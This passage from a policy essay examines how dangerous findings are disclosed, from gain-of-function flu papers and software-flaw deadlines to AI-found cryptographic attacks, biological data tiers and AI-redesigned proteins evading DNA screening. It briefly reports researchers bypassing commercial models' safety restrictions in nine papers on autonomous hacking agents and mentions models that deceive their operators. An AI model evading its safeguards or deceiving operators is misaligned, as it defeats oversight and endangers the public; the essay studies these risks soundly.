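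In the autumn of 2026, kz24.news' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reported that a scientific advisory board to the UN secretary-general had warned that mirror cells might slip past natural barriers, and that RAND had proposed a strategy to keep anyone in the world from making them. British government advisers were less sure of the danger, noting that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported progress toward detecting mirror life, an early step in building a defense.

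Disclosure was unusually easy in this case because the people with the most to lose from a ban were among those who asked for it, no company sold a product that depended on mirror organisms, and the warning could be convincing without instructions for making them. The H5N1 researchers had none of these advantages, and AI developers rarely have them.

### What the papers gave to medicine, and what misuse followed

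Reconstructing the 1918 virus let researchers test defenses against it, and the results were reassuring. Existing antiviral drugs worked on viruses carrying some of its genes, and in 2010 a team showed that the vaccine against the 2009 flu pandemic protected mice from the 1918 virus. A terrorist who rebuilt the virus today would also face a population with some immunity to its descendants. These findings lowered the danger that the publication had created, but nobody could have counted on that in 2005.

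The benefit of the H5N1 papers is harder to establish. The two 2012 papers contributed to a list of genetic changes that may help flu adapt to mammals. Health agencies compare new bird flu viruses with this list to help decide which strains to watch and which vaccines to prepare. But earlier research on natural viruses had already identified some of the changes, and the same change can have different effects in different strains. Agencies also consider how many people and animals a virus has infected. It would therefore be difficult to attribute any particular vaccine to the papers.

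In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson asks for a single case where dangerous gain-of-function work helped produce a diagnostic test, a drug or a vaccine. He argues that virologists can learn what they need from natural viruses, and gives the example of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship from Tierra del Fuego. Scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that this virus does not spread easily between people. He was responding to Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, who wrote in the *Baltimore Sun* in August 2026 that the US needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics.

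Wain-Hobson's challenge depends heavily on what counts as "dangerous." Gain of function broadly means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and such changes often happen in nature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Researchers adapted coronaviruses to infect laboratory mice to test drugs and vaccines, including one of the first Covid-19 vaccines. This changed which species the viruses could infect, which is one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. Wain-Hobson could reply that a virus adapted to mice isn't dangerous to people and so falls outside the ban. If so, every useful example will turn out to be permitted research, and his challenge becomes very hard to meet.

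There is no public evidence that anyone has used the 1918 or H5N1 papers to cause harm. In the worst biological attack in recent US history, someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. Investigators traced the strain to an Army research institute, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist there, had sent the letters. He died before any trial, and some people still doubt his guilt. Restricting such research to approved government laboratories would not have stopped an insider. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed when it tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Both cases suggest that a lack of laboratory skill and material limited attackers more than a lack of published papers did, although AI models that can guide a beginner may change that.

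The evidence for accidents is stronger. A flu strain that reappeared in 1977 after about twenty years was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether the Covid-19 pandemic began in a laboratory. Accidents come from doing experiments, so they are a more direct argument against the research than against publishing its results, except where publication leads more laboratories to repeat the experiments.

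### Harm that nobody can observe

The 14 years without a deliberate release since the H5N1 papers were published are only weak evidence that the majority on the advisory board was right. If publication had created a 1 percent chance of a release each year, the chance of 14 years without one would be 0.99^14, or about 87 percent, compared with 100 percent if publication had created no risk. With a 5 percent chance each year, it would still be about 49 percent. The yearly chance would have to be around 20 percent before 14 years without a release became really surprising, at about 4 percent. Yet if a release would kill 10 million people, even a 1 percent yearly chance would mean 100,000 expected deaths a year, which would far outweigh any plausible benefit of the two papers.

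The benefits are partly invisible too. A list of warning signs for pandemic flu is most valuable when a pandemic strain appears. An outbreak that health officials stop early looks like one that was never going to spread. Nobody can count the tuberculosis treatments the suspended projects might have produced, or the students who chose another field because the rules seemed unpredictable.

These cases are also a poor sample. They became famous because someone raised an alarm before or soon after publication. Scientists who quietly dropped a dangerous idea left no paper, and a state program that learned from a published paper would hide the fact. The known cases also differ too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of publication. In 1974 scientists paused before doing the experiments, in 2012 the disputed experiments were already finished, and in 2024 scientists warned about work that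 was not yet possible.

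## What computer security and cryptography show about disclosure

People who study software flaws have thousands of cases to learn from, while biologists have a handful of famous ones. They can record when someone reported a software flaw, when the maker fixed it and when attackers began to use it. They can then compare flaws disclosed in different ways.

### How deadlines arose

Someone who finds a flaw in a company's program can publish the details immediately (full disclosure), tell nobody (non-disclosure), or tell the maker first and the public later (coordinated disclosure). *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a long dispute over these choices. Many security practitioners wanted full disclosure because it forces makers to act and tells users about the risk. Makers and public computer emergency centers preferred coordinated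 disclosure.

Keeping a software flaw secret appeals mostly to people who want to use it. Spies and police break into computers through flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, and the US government has a formal process for deciding which to report and which to keep. Criminals want these flaws too, and Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for them than the software's maker.

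Well-meaning people who found a software flaw used to tell the maker and then wait for a repair, sometimes indefinitely. In the 1990s, people who were tired of waiting set up public mailing lists and published flaws there whether or not a repair existed. A fixed deadline is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately, then publishes when the deadline passes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, adopted a well-known version in 2021. Makers had up to 90 days to write a repair, and users then had 30 more to install it.

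### Does disclosure speed up repairs?

The case for deadlines assumes that software companies fix flaws faster when they face publication. Telang and Wattal found in 2005 that these companies lose market value when someone discloses a flaw in their products, which gives them a reason to hurry. In the same year, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang compared patch times using two public collections of flaw records and concluded that early disclosure led companies to release patches sooner. They also concluded that companies responded faster to flaws disclosed through CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University.

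A later analysis of their data makes the conclusion less certain. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, re-analyzed 2,242 records from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly known flaws went unrepaired for longer than flaws that only the maker knew about. That might be because finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers repair those first, so the post used a statistical model that adjusted for severity, year and type of maker. It interprets the result as showing that makers took 35 percent longer, on average, to repair private flaws.

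That reading seems to be backward. The model, a Cox regression, estimates the rate of repair, so a positive coefficient means faster repair, and the coefficient behind the 35 percent figure is positive. The output also implies that, for a flaw of average severity, makers repaired private flaws faster in 2001 and 2002 but more slowly in 2003. The model's fit is very poor, according to the blog itself. The belief that publicity hurries makers is plausible, and a published study supports it, but these data support it only weakly.

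### Does disclosure bring more attacks?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied what attackers do by using 14 "honeypots," computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to break in is an attack. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted the attacks on each during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public without a fix, and the rest were public with one.

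The number of attacks varies over time, so the researchers compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on secret flaws over the same period. On this measure, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and repairing a published flaw removed 0.48.

The calculation contains a mistake. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the published table enters this as a rise of 1.96. Recalculating from the study's own period averages, which also removes some smaller slips, gives different results:

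| Event | Change in daily attacks, as published | Change in daily attacks, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw | +0.74 | +0.27 |
| The maker repairs a published flaw | −0.48 | +0.02 |
| The maker repairs a secret flaw, which also makes it public | +0.25 | +0.29 |

Even the remaining increases depend on a burst of attacks on secret flaws in the first period, and that burst was so erratic that it could easily be due to chance.

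The study's other methods also give conflicting estimates of how repairs affect attacks. When Arora and colleagues compared the same flaw at different stages, publication added about 0.11 attacks a day and a repair added another 0.17. In a model that also accounted for the passage of time, repairs cut attacks on known flaws by about 31 a day, although the average flaw in the sample drew fewer than one attack a day. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, which is too few to choose between these estimates.

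On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication if there was no repair, but 16 days after if a repair came out at the same time. This supports the assumption in Landolt and colleagues' game that attackers learn from repairs.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared fully disclosed security flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more of the potential targets, but the total number of attacks was no higher. If that holds generally, the harm from full disclosure depends on how many users can protect themselves before the early attacks arrive. The effect was larger when many flaws were being reported at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

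### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until somebody else finds it. The chance of rediscovery therefore measures substitute access, and researchers have estimated it in two main ways.

One method is to count how often two people report the same flaw to its maker. In 2005 Andy Ozment counted the Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one finder. Herr and colleagues did something similar with more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They had to correct their first version because it relied on labels in Chrome's records. Some reports were labeled as duplicates when one person had reported twice or Google's automatic testing had produced both. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage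 points.

Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, took the other approach for RAND. She obtained data on 207 working attacks and the flaws they exploited from a private group whose skills resembled those of a state agency. She then checked how many of the flaws had become public through someone else's work.

| Source | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft credits more than one finder | Just under 8% |
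| Herr and colleagues | Two separate parties report one flaw | 12.7% overall; 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |
| Ablon | Outsiders find and publish a flaw that a private group holds | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% over 14 years |

These rates lead to opposite conclusions about keeping a flaw secret for 90 days. In Ablon's data, outsiders would find fewer than one flaw in a hundred during that time. But Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so at least 6 percent of all Chrome flaws and 13 percent of all Android flaws were rediscovered within that month.

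Part of the gap comes from who was looking for flaws. People who report flaws for a reward tend to search the same popular programs with similar tools, while Ablon's group hunted for flaws that would stay useful. Its flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. Neither method measures how often a hostile group secretly holds the same flaw, which is what a government most needs to know. Herr and colleagues offer limited evidence on this: somebody else had already been using one of five serious flaws in a leaked collection from the US National Security Agency. They warn against reading much into a sample of five.

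A low rate of rediscovery may mean that flaws are hard to find, in which case an undisclosed flaw is fairly likely to stay secret. It may also mean, as Ablon points out, that programs contain so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case repairing any single flaw protects users very little. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that finding flaws did not improve software enough to justify disclosing them. That argument weakens if AI can find most of a program's flaws.

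### Shorter deadlines in 2026

In November 2026 two of the most active finders of flaws announced that their old deadlines no longer worked. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in programs where it had once found a few a year. It could no longer negotiate with makers over each one. Three days later came Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* give the details:

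| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now, 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 | From January 1, 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| Delay after a repair | None beyond the deadline | 30 days before full technical details, down from 45 |
| Flaws that are hard to repair | Extra time on rare occasions, mainly for hardware | A schedule worked out with the maker |

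Both changes assume that flaws now stay secret for less time. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. If Ablon's rate still applied, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days would carry almost no risk, and there would be little reason to hurry makers. A new count of duplicate reports, separating flaws found by AI from the rest, would show how much the risk has risen.

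The two organizations disagree about whether to keep withholding the explanation of a flaw once a repair exists. Anthropic does, but Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out the flaw from its repair almost immediately, so waiting another month only makes users feel safer than they are. In 2003 the first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw and its repair appeared together. Kevin Jones, head of information security at the drug company Bayer, said in June 2026 that software suppliers now put the time from repair to attack at six hours and 40 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*. His figure is secondhand and not directly comparable with the 2003 one, but a drop from weeks to hours would support Silvanovich's view. It would also mean that coordinated disclosure mainly protects users before a repair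 comes out, and that afterward their safety depends on how fast they can install it.

Anthropic and Project Zero also differ over severity. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix worse flaws. Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it does but not how soon an attacker will find it. Yet the expected harm from a secret flaw is the chance that someone finds it multiplied by the damage, so if two flaws are equally easy to find, the one that would do ten times the damage is ten times as urgent.

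Makers told Project Zero that sudden short deadlines would reveal flaws to attackers before they were fixed. Such deadlines might also force makers to handle Project Zero's reports before more severe ones from other people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* adds that some makers might stop trying to meet the deadlines. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that the volunteers who maintain free software would "just burn out and give up." By November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new flaws that year, more than twice the total for 2025.

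These objections are strongest where makers are already working as fast as they can. A deadline helps by making a flaw a higher priority for its maker. If flaws arrive faster than staff can repair them, a shorter deadline changes the order of repairs but can't clear the backlog. Details of the remaining flaws then become public with no repair available, which amounts to full disclosure. The 2015 study found that full disclosure had its largest effect on attacks in busy periods. Anthropic tries to reduce the burden on makers by including a proposed repair in its reports where it can. Since writing and testing repairs takes so much of a defender's time, this may help more than the choice between a 30-day and a 45-day deadline.

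Users face tighter deadlines too. India's computer emergency team now expects organizations to repair internet-facing flaws within 12 hours if attackers are already using them. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners called this a "logistical nightmare" for companies spread across time zones and warned that it could encourage rushed repairs.

### Publishing the tools that attack

Coordinated disclosure was developed for individual flaws, but a researcher who builds a tool for breaking into computers may have no new flaw to report and no single maker to warn. Governments tried to restrict such tools in 2013 by adding "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Researchers and companies objected that the rule would stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders. The US declined to adopt it as written, and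 negotiators later narrowed it.

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each presented and tested one of the newest tools, an AI agent that carries out break-ins by itself. Researchers released the agent's code with 21 of the papers and printed the instructions that directed its attacks in another six. In four, they said they were withholding the code or limiting access to it for security reasons. The other 23 papers did not mention availability.

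Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if the researchers reported a newly found weakness to whoever could fix it, limited access to the tool, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Only four of the 27 papers that released code or instructions included a concrete countermeasure. Seven more offered general advice, such as tightening a system's settings. Four of the 27 papers that released neither also had a concrete countermeasure, but in every case it was limiting access.

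Many researchers released their work knowing that others could misuse it. Among the papers that released something, 70 percent mentioned this risk, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Of all the papers, 91 percent described protections for the researchers' own experiment, such as running the agent on an isolated network, but these do nothing to stop a criminal who downloads the agent. In nine papers, the researchers got around a commercial model's safety restrictions, and none of these papers reported telling the company how.

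The survey records what researchers wrote, so it may miss private warnings. It also doesn't show that anyone misused the tools. Most of the papers apply known attacks to known flaws, and an agent built in 2023 may add little to what a criminal could do with a newer model. But an agent becomes more dangerous each time someone connects it to a better model, and only two of the papers discuss this. Several leading security conferences now require authors to discuss ethics and may reject papers that don't. Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will change much, because a researcher can satisfy most of them by describing the harm without doing anything to prevent it.

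### Three disclosures about cryptography

Cryptography depends on openness in a way that most software doesn't. Designers publish a new scheme and invite others to break it, because a scheme that has survived years of attack deserves more trust than one nobody has tested. A weakness in a scheme that people already use is harder to deal with, because its owner can't repair the mathematics and every program and device that relies on it has to switch to another scheme.

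On July 28, 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic, reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK was a candidate for a quantum-resistant US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved its key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the report.

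Publishing the attack kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard, and it exposed no users because nobody had deployed HAWK. The case for openness is about as strong here as it can be. It would have been much weaker a few years later if phones and banks had been using HAWK by then.

A harder case came on November 30, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. An internal Claude model had produced the results, and a computer had checked the proofs. Three papers supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. That is much faster than the exponential time designers like to rely on, but it can still be very slow. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential attack might take 2^1,024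 steps, and a quasi-polynomial one might take 1,024^10, or 2^100.

Users therefore needed to know whether the attack affected the systems they used. A panel of outside cryptographers found that the attack did not break the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to continue moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. On December 3, NIST, the US standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

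Publication let independent experts check an alarming result within days. Without that check, organizations might have abandoned the new standards and kept using older methods that are more vulnerable to quantum computers. But publication also gave others a starting point for improving the attack, and the panel expects someone to improve it. Whether publishing was wise depends on whether defenders can replace a standard before a better attack arrives.

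Governments chose differently in a third case that same week, when US officials urged a faster switch to new cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about current methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

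The officials disclosed that a problem exists and what to do about it, but not how it works. This resembles the delayed level in Navaie's scheme, and it suits a danger that users can escape only by replacing equipment over months or years. The announcement may be an attention hazard, since hostile states can infer from it that a search would be worthwhile. Outsiders also can't judge whether the urgency is justified, which cryptographers could do with the lattice papers. A company deciding whether to spend millions on an early switch has to trust the officials, some of whom work for governments that also keep software flaws secret to use for spying.

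### Reporting dangerous abilities like flaws

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose extending the custom from flaws in software to dangerous abilities in AI models. Suppose a developer's testers discover before release that a model can plan attacks on power stations. Under the proposal:

1. The finder, who might be a developer, an outside evaluator or an independent researcher, reports the ability to a coordinator inside the US government.
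2. The coordinator judges how serious it is and passes important reports to defenders, such as government agencies with responsibility for the threatened area and other AI companies.
3. The defenders prepare, with as much time as possible before the information becomes public.

In the power station example, the developer and the government could use the model to find and repair weak points first. O'Brien and colleagues also imagine a case in which an improvement to a freely available biological design tool makes it easier to design pathogens. In that case, reports would let the government follow the technology's progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

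They acknowledge that developers have reasons not to report bad news to a government, and that no agency is clearly in charge of newer dangers, such as models that deceive their operators. Experts they interviewed repeatedly complained that nobody had precisely defined what counts as a dangerous ability. Companies might then overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything to avoid liability, or report too little because they were unsure of legal protection. The proposal's definition came from a 2023 presidential order that also required some reporting. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

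A more basic difficulty is that a model's ability has no obvious repair. Project Zero reports a software flaw to the one company that can fix it. A developer might train a model to refuse certain requests, but that wouldn't protect anyone from a rival's model with the same ability. The organizations that can reduce the harm may be hospitals, power companies or vaccine makers, none of which built the model. A coordinator is more useful here than in software, because the finder may not know whom to warn. But the coordinator can't set a deadline and expect the problem to be gone by then.

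### Where no repair exists

The new deadlines already have exceptions for repairs that are slow or hard to distribute. Project Zero allowed extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in computer processors. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic will agree on separate schedules for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical specification.

Whether publishing a flaw helps users depends largely on whether it can be repaired. Suppose outsiders have a 5.7 percent chance each year of finding a secret flaw, as in Ablon's data. If the maker needs 30 days to repair it, the chance that outsiders find it in that time is about 0.5 percent, and publishing afterward does little harm to users who have installed the repair. If no repair is possible, publication gives the flaw to every attacker at once, while secrecy has a 56 percent chance of lasting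 ten years. If the yearly chance of rediscovery were 50 percent, secrecy would have only a 3 percent chance of lasting even five years. Even then, publishing sooner would protect people only if they could act on the information.

Pathogen research is closer to the second case. No one can fix human biology by a set date, so publishing the details of a dangerous virus does not pressure anyone to do so. Happe, Cito and Wachter also point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, while an AI agent that attacks computers costs very little to start and almost nothing to copy. The measurements from computer security cannot be used to estimate how long the cost of a laboratory will keep attackers out.

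Even when no repair exists, disclosure can help people avoid a danger or prepare for it. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme, and banks can replace old cryptography, though that won't protect messages a spy has already recorded. The California team that withheld a toxin's sequence in 2013 tied publication to the arrival of a treatment instead of a date. This avoids exposing people before they have protection, but it removes the pressure to act. Finders of software flaws invented deadlines to create that pressure. If nobody is working on a treatment, the secret can last as long as the nuclear secrets did. A fixed date for an outside review would restore some of the pressure without committing anyone to publish.

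## Experiments on safeguards for biological data and AI models

Sharing with safeguards fails if the safeguards don't work. Since 2025, biologists and AI developers have tested several and proposed others that nobody has yet tried on a large scale.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Evo 2 is an AI model that learns from DNA by predicting the next letter in a sequence, much as a chatbot learns from text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world, as they describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They released the weights, code and training data for anyone to download. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants) out of the training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

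They checked the effect in two ways. First, they measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a sequence, and found that Evo 2's was high for eukaryotic viruses. Second, they tested whether the model could judge mutations in proteins from viruses that infect people. They found no correlation between the probability Evo 2 gave each mutated protein and laboratory measurements of how well the protein worked. Jassi Pannu, a Johns Hopkins researcher who worked on Evo 2, said in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the model's performance on such tasks was effectively random, not just a little worse.

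Evo 2 still predicted the effects of mutations in human and bacterial proteins about as well as the best comparable models. A classifier built on it gave the best results yet in judging unexplained variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. But the team never trained a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so nobody can say exactly how much the exclusion reduced the model's ability with viruses, or whether it made the model worse in other areas.

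EvolutionaryScale did make that comparison for ESM3, its protein-design model. For the open version, it removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. This left 2.78 billion natural proteins for training. Pannu says the company also trained a version on all its chosen data, and that the filtered version did worse on the same viral tasks. This is better evidence that the missing data caused the drop, although the drop seems to have been smaller than Evo 2's near-total failure.

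Excluding data also removes abilities that people want. A model that can't judge mutations in human viruses can't help a vaccine designer anticipate the next variant. Many gene therapies also use modified viruses that infect eukaryotes to carry genes into a patient's cells.

Later training on the excluded data can restore some of the lost ability. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that excluding data slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them outright. How long it delays them depends partly on how easily they can get the data.

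### Five levels of biological data

In February 2026 *Science* published a proposal to control the most dangerous data before AI developers can get them. It would sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, define the levels in a companion paper, and Pannu, a co-author of both, described in the interview how access would work:

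| Level | Data it covers | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Researchers who open an account and say who they are |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Researchers whose identity someone has formally verified |
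| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Researchers with approval for a stated use |
| 4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Researchers who also pass advance screening, under the closest monitoring |

At levels 3 and 4, the data would stay in a "trusted research environment." Researchers would send their programs to the data, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY already works this way with the health records of about 95 percent of the UK population. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that this works for training large AI models, which would need secure computing on a scale these systems don't have. They would also forbid researchers to take the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data out of the environment, so nobody could publish such a model openly.

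Pannu guesses that about 99 percent of biological data would stay at level 0, though she says there are no real numbers because nobody tracks these datasets. She expects the controls at levels 3 and 4 to affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories, or fewer, but little is known about what private companies produce.

The controls would apply only to new data. Jaime Yassif, in an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, argues that removing data already on the internet would probably fail and would harm public health systems that rely on it. Most of the data needed for future models doesn't exist yet, she says, so there is still time to decide how to store it. A US National Academies report supports her on this point, finding a shortage of good data linking traits such as virulence to a pathogen's genes, according to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness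 and biosecurity guardrails*. For now, that shortage provides some of the protection that the top levels are meant to provide later.

The experiments support the lowest level of this scale better than the highest. Evo 2 and ESM3 lost ability when their developers removed sequences and structures from the training data, but these are level 1 data and largely public already. The strictest controls would cover functional data, which measure what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such data matter most because a virus's behavior is hard to predict from its genes alone. They admit that several models use only sequences to predict how well a virus will do, and that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences alone. Training otherwise identical models with and without each kind of data, as EvolutionaryScale did with viral proteins, could test the assumption.

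### Objections from open science

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the levels to January 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and vaccine designers were using the results. Much of that work might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The *Science* proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to act before anyone knew the outbreak would become a pandemic, and it might not have met by then.

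A rule could automatically exempt any newly discovered human virus for its first few months. That would avoid the delay but release dangerous details about a virus while nobody had a vaccine. In January 2020 that would clearly have been worth the risk, since SARS-CoV-2 was already spreading and defenders needed the data more than any attacker did. The exemption would be harder to defend for a virus found in one patient who infected nobody else.

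An earlier post from the same university, *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), warns that a young scientist who follows the rules by restricting a release could lose credit to one who posts everything. Its author serves on academic promotion committees, which took years to start giving credit for open-source software. Most of them still wouldn't count a restricted release as a contribution. Rosetta Commons adds that badly designed safeguards could hold back researchers in poorer laboratories, who depend on free software to study disease.

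Pannu thinks legitimate researchers should get the data, but nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it," according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. She worries mostly about small groups and individuals, and thinks even minor barriers would hinder them. She expects governments to have less interest in a weapon that would also infect their own people. Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit the burden on scientists by asking for clear definitions, guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The US committees that control access to human genetic data offer few of these protections and can take months to answer a request.

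An independent board would write the rules, which would also bind privately funded scientists. That is broader than the US policy of July 2026, which works mainly through federal funding. But a national board would have no power over laboratories abroad, and a dataset posted in one country is available everywhere.

### Managed access to biology models

NTI's proposals concern who may use a finished model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort tools into four levels of risk and set looser conditions for people who use a tool through its developer's interface than for people who download it:

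| Risk | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Learns from genomes across all of life, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs versions of a gene therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
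| High | Learns from dangerous pathogens and new experiments on their variants | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use it |

The checks get stricter as the risk rises. For a low-risk download, an email address from a university or company might be enough. For medium risk, a developer might call the applicant or ask for government identification, then look for publications or other links to science. For high risk, someone would also check the applicant's grant documents and perhaps phone a colleague. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA suppliers make before filling an order for DNA that resembles a dangerous pathogen's.

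Evo 2 resembles the low-risk example, so under these rules its developers would have had to find out who was downloading it. They might argue that leaving the viruses out of its training data moved it down a level. Carter and Butchello do not say how much credit developers should get for excluding data, although a rule granting such credit could encourage more of them to do so.

They answer the worry about poorer laboratories by arguing that a free model is useless to someone without the computers or skill to run it. An interface supplies both, so it may reach more scientists than a download would. But checks on users' legitimacy tend to favor famous institutions, and several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria for newer institutions and those in poorer countries. A university laboratory whose staff leave every few years may also struggle to run such a service, so they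 suggest shared platforms.

Identity checks do not reveal what someone intends. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed every check in the table. *Know your scientist*, a proposal modeled on banks' rules against money laundering, tries to address this by adding surveillance to identity checks. Institutions would vouch for their researchers, software would screen the model's output, and the host would watch each user's behavior over time for worrying patterns.

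Carter and Butchello based their framework on interviews and case studies. They didn't test whether impostors could get through the checks or how many honest applicants the checks would turn away. NTI plans to build a platform to demonstrate managed access, and such a platform could measure both.

### A flaw in DNA screening, repaired before publication

Most people who design a protein on a computer have to order the matching DNA from a supplier to make it. Many suppliers voluntarily screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence changes while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same.

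In October 2025 *Science* published a test of this weakness by a team led by Microsoft researchers. Working only on computers, the team used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and found that the screening programs missed many of them. They discovered this in late 2023 and, before publishing, told the makers of the programs, who spent months repairing them in private. The repaired programs flagged on average about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

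The team published its findings but judged that some of its data and tools could help someone evade screening. It placed these with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization that provides tiered access to them, as Carter and Butchello describe. IBBIS offers the kind of vetted access that the journals lacked in the H5N1 dispute.

The case is close to a full example of sharing with safeguards because it combines a private warning, a repair and a partial release. It worked partly because the flaw was in screening software, which the few organizations that wrote it could repair.

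The 97 percent measures what the programs flag, not how many attacks they would stop. Repairing a program doesn't help at a supplier that doesn't screen its orders. But many of the redesigned proteins may be harmless. Rosetta Commons reports that when researchers made some in the laboratory, simple proteins often kept their function but enzymes didn't work. To find out which designs worked, an attacker would have to make and test them, which takes the same laboratory skills as before.

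### How much AI helps novices

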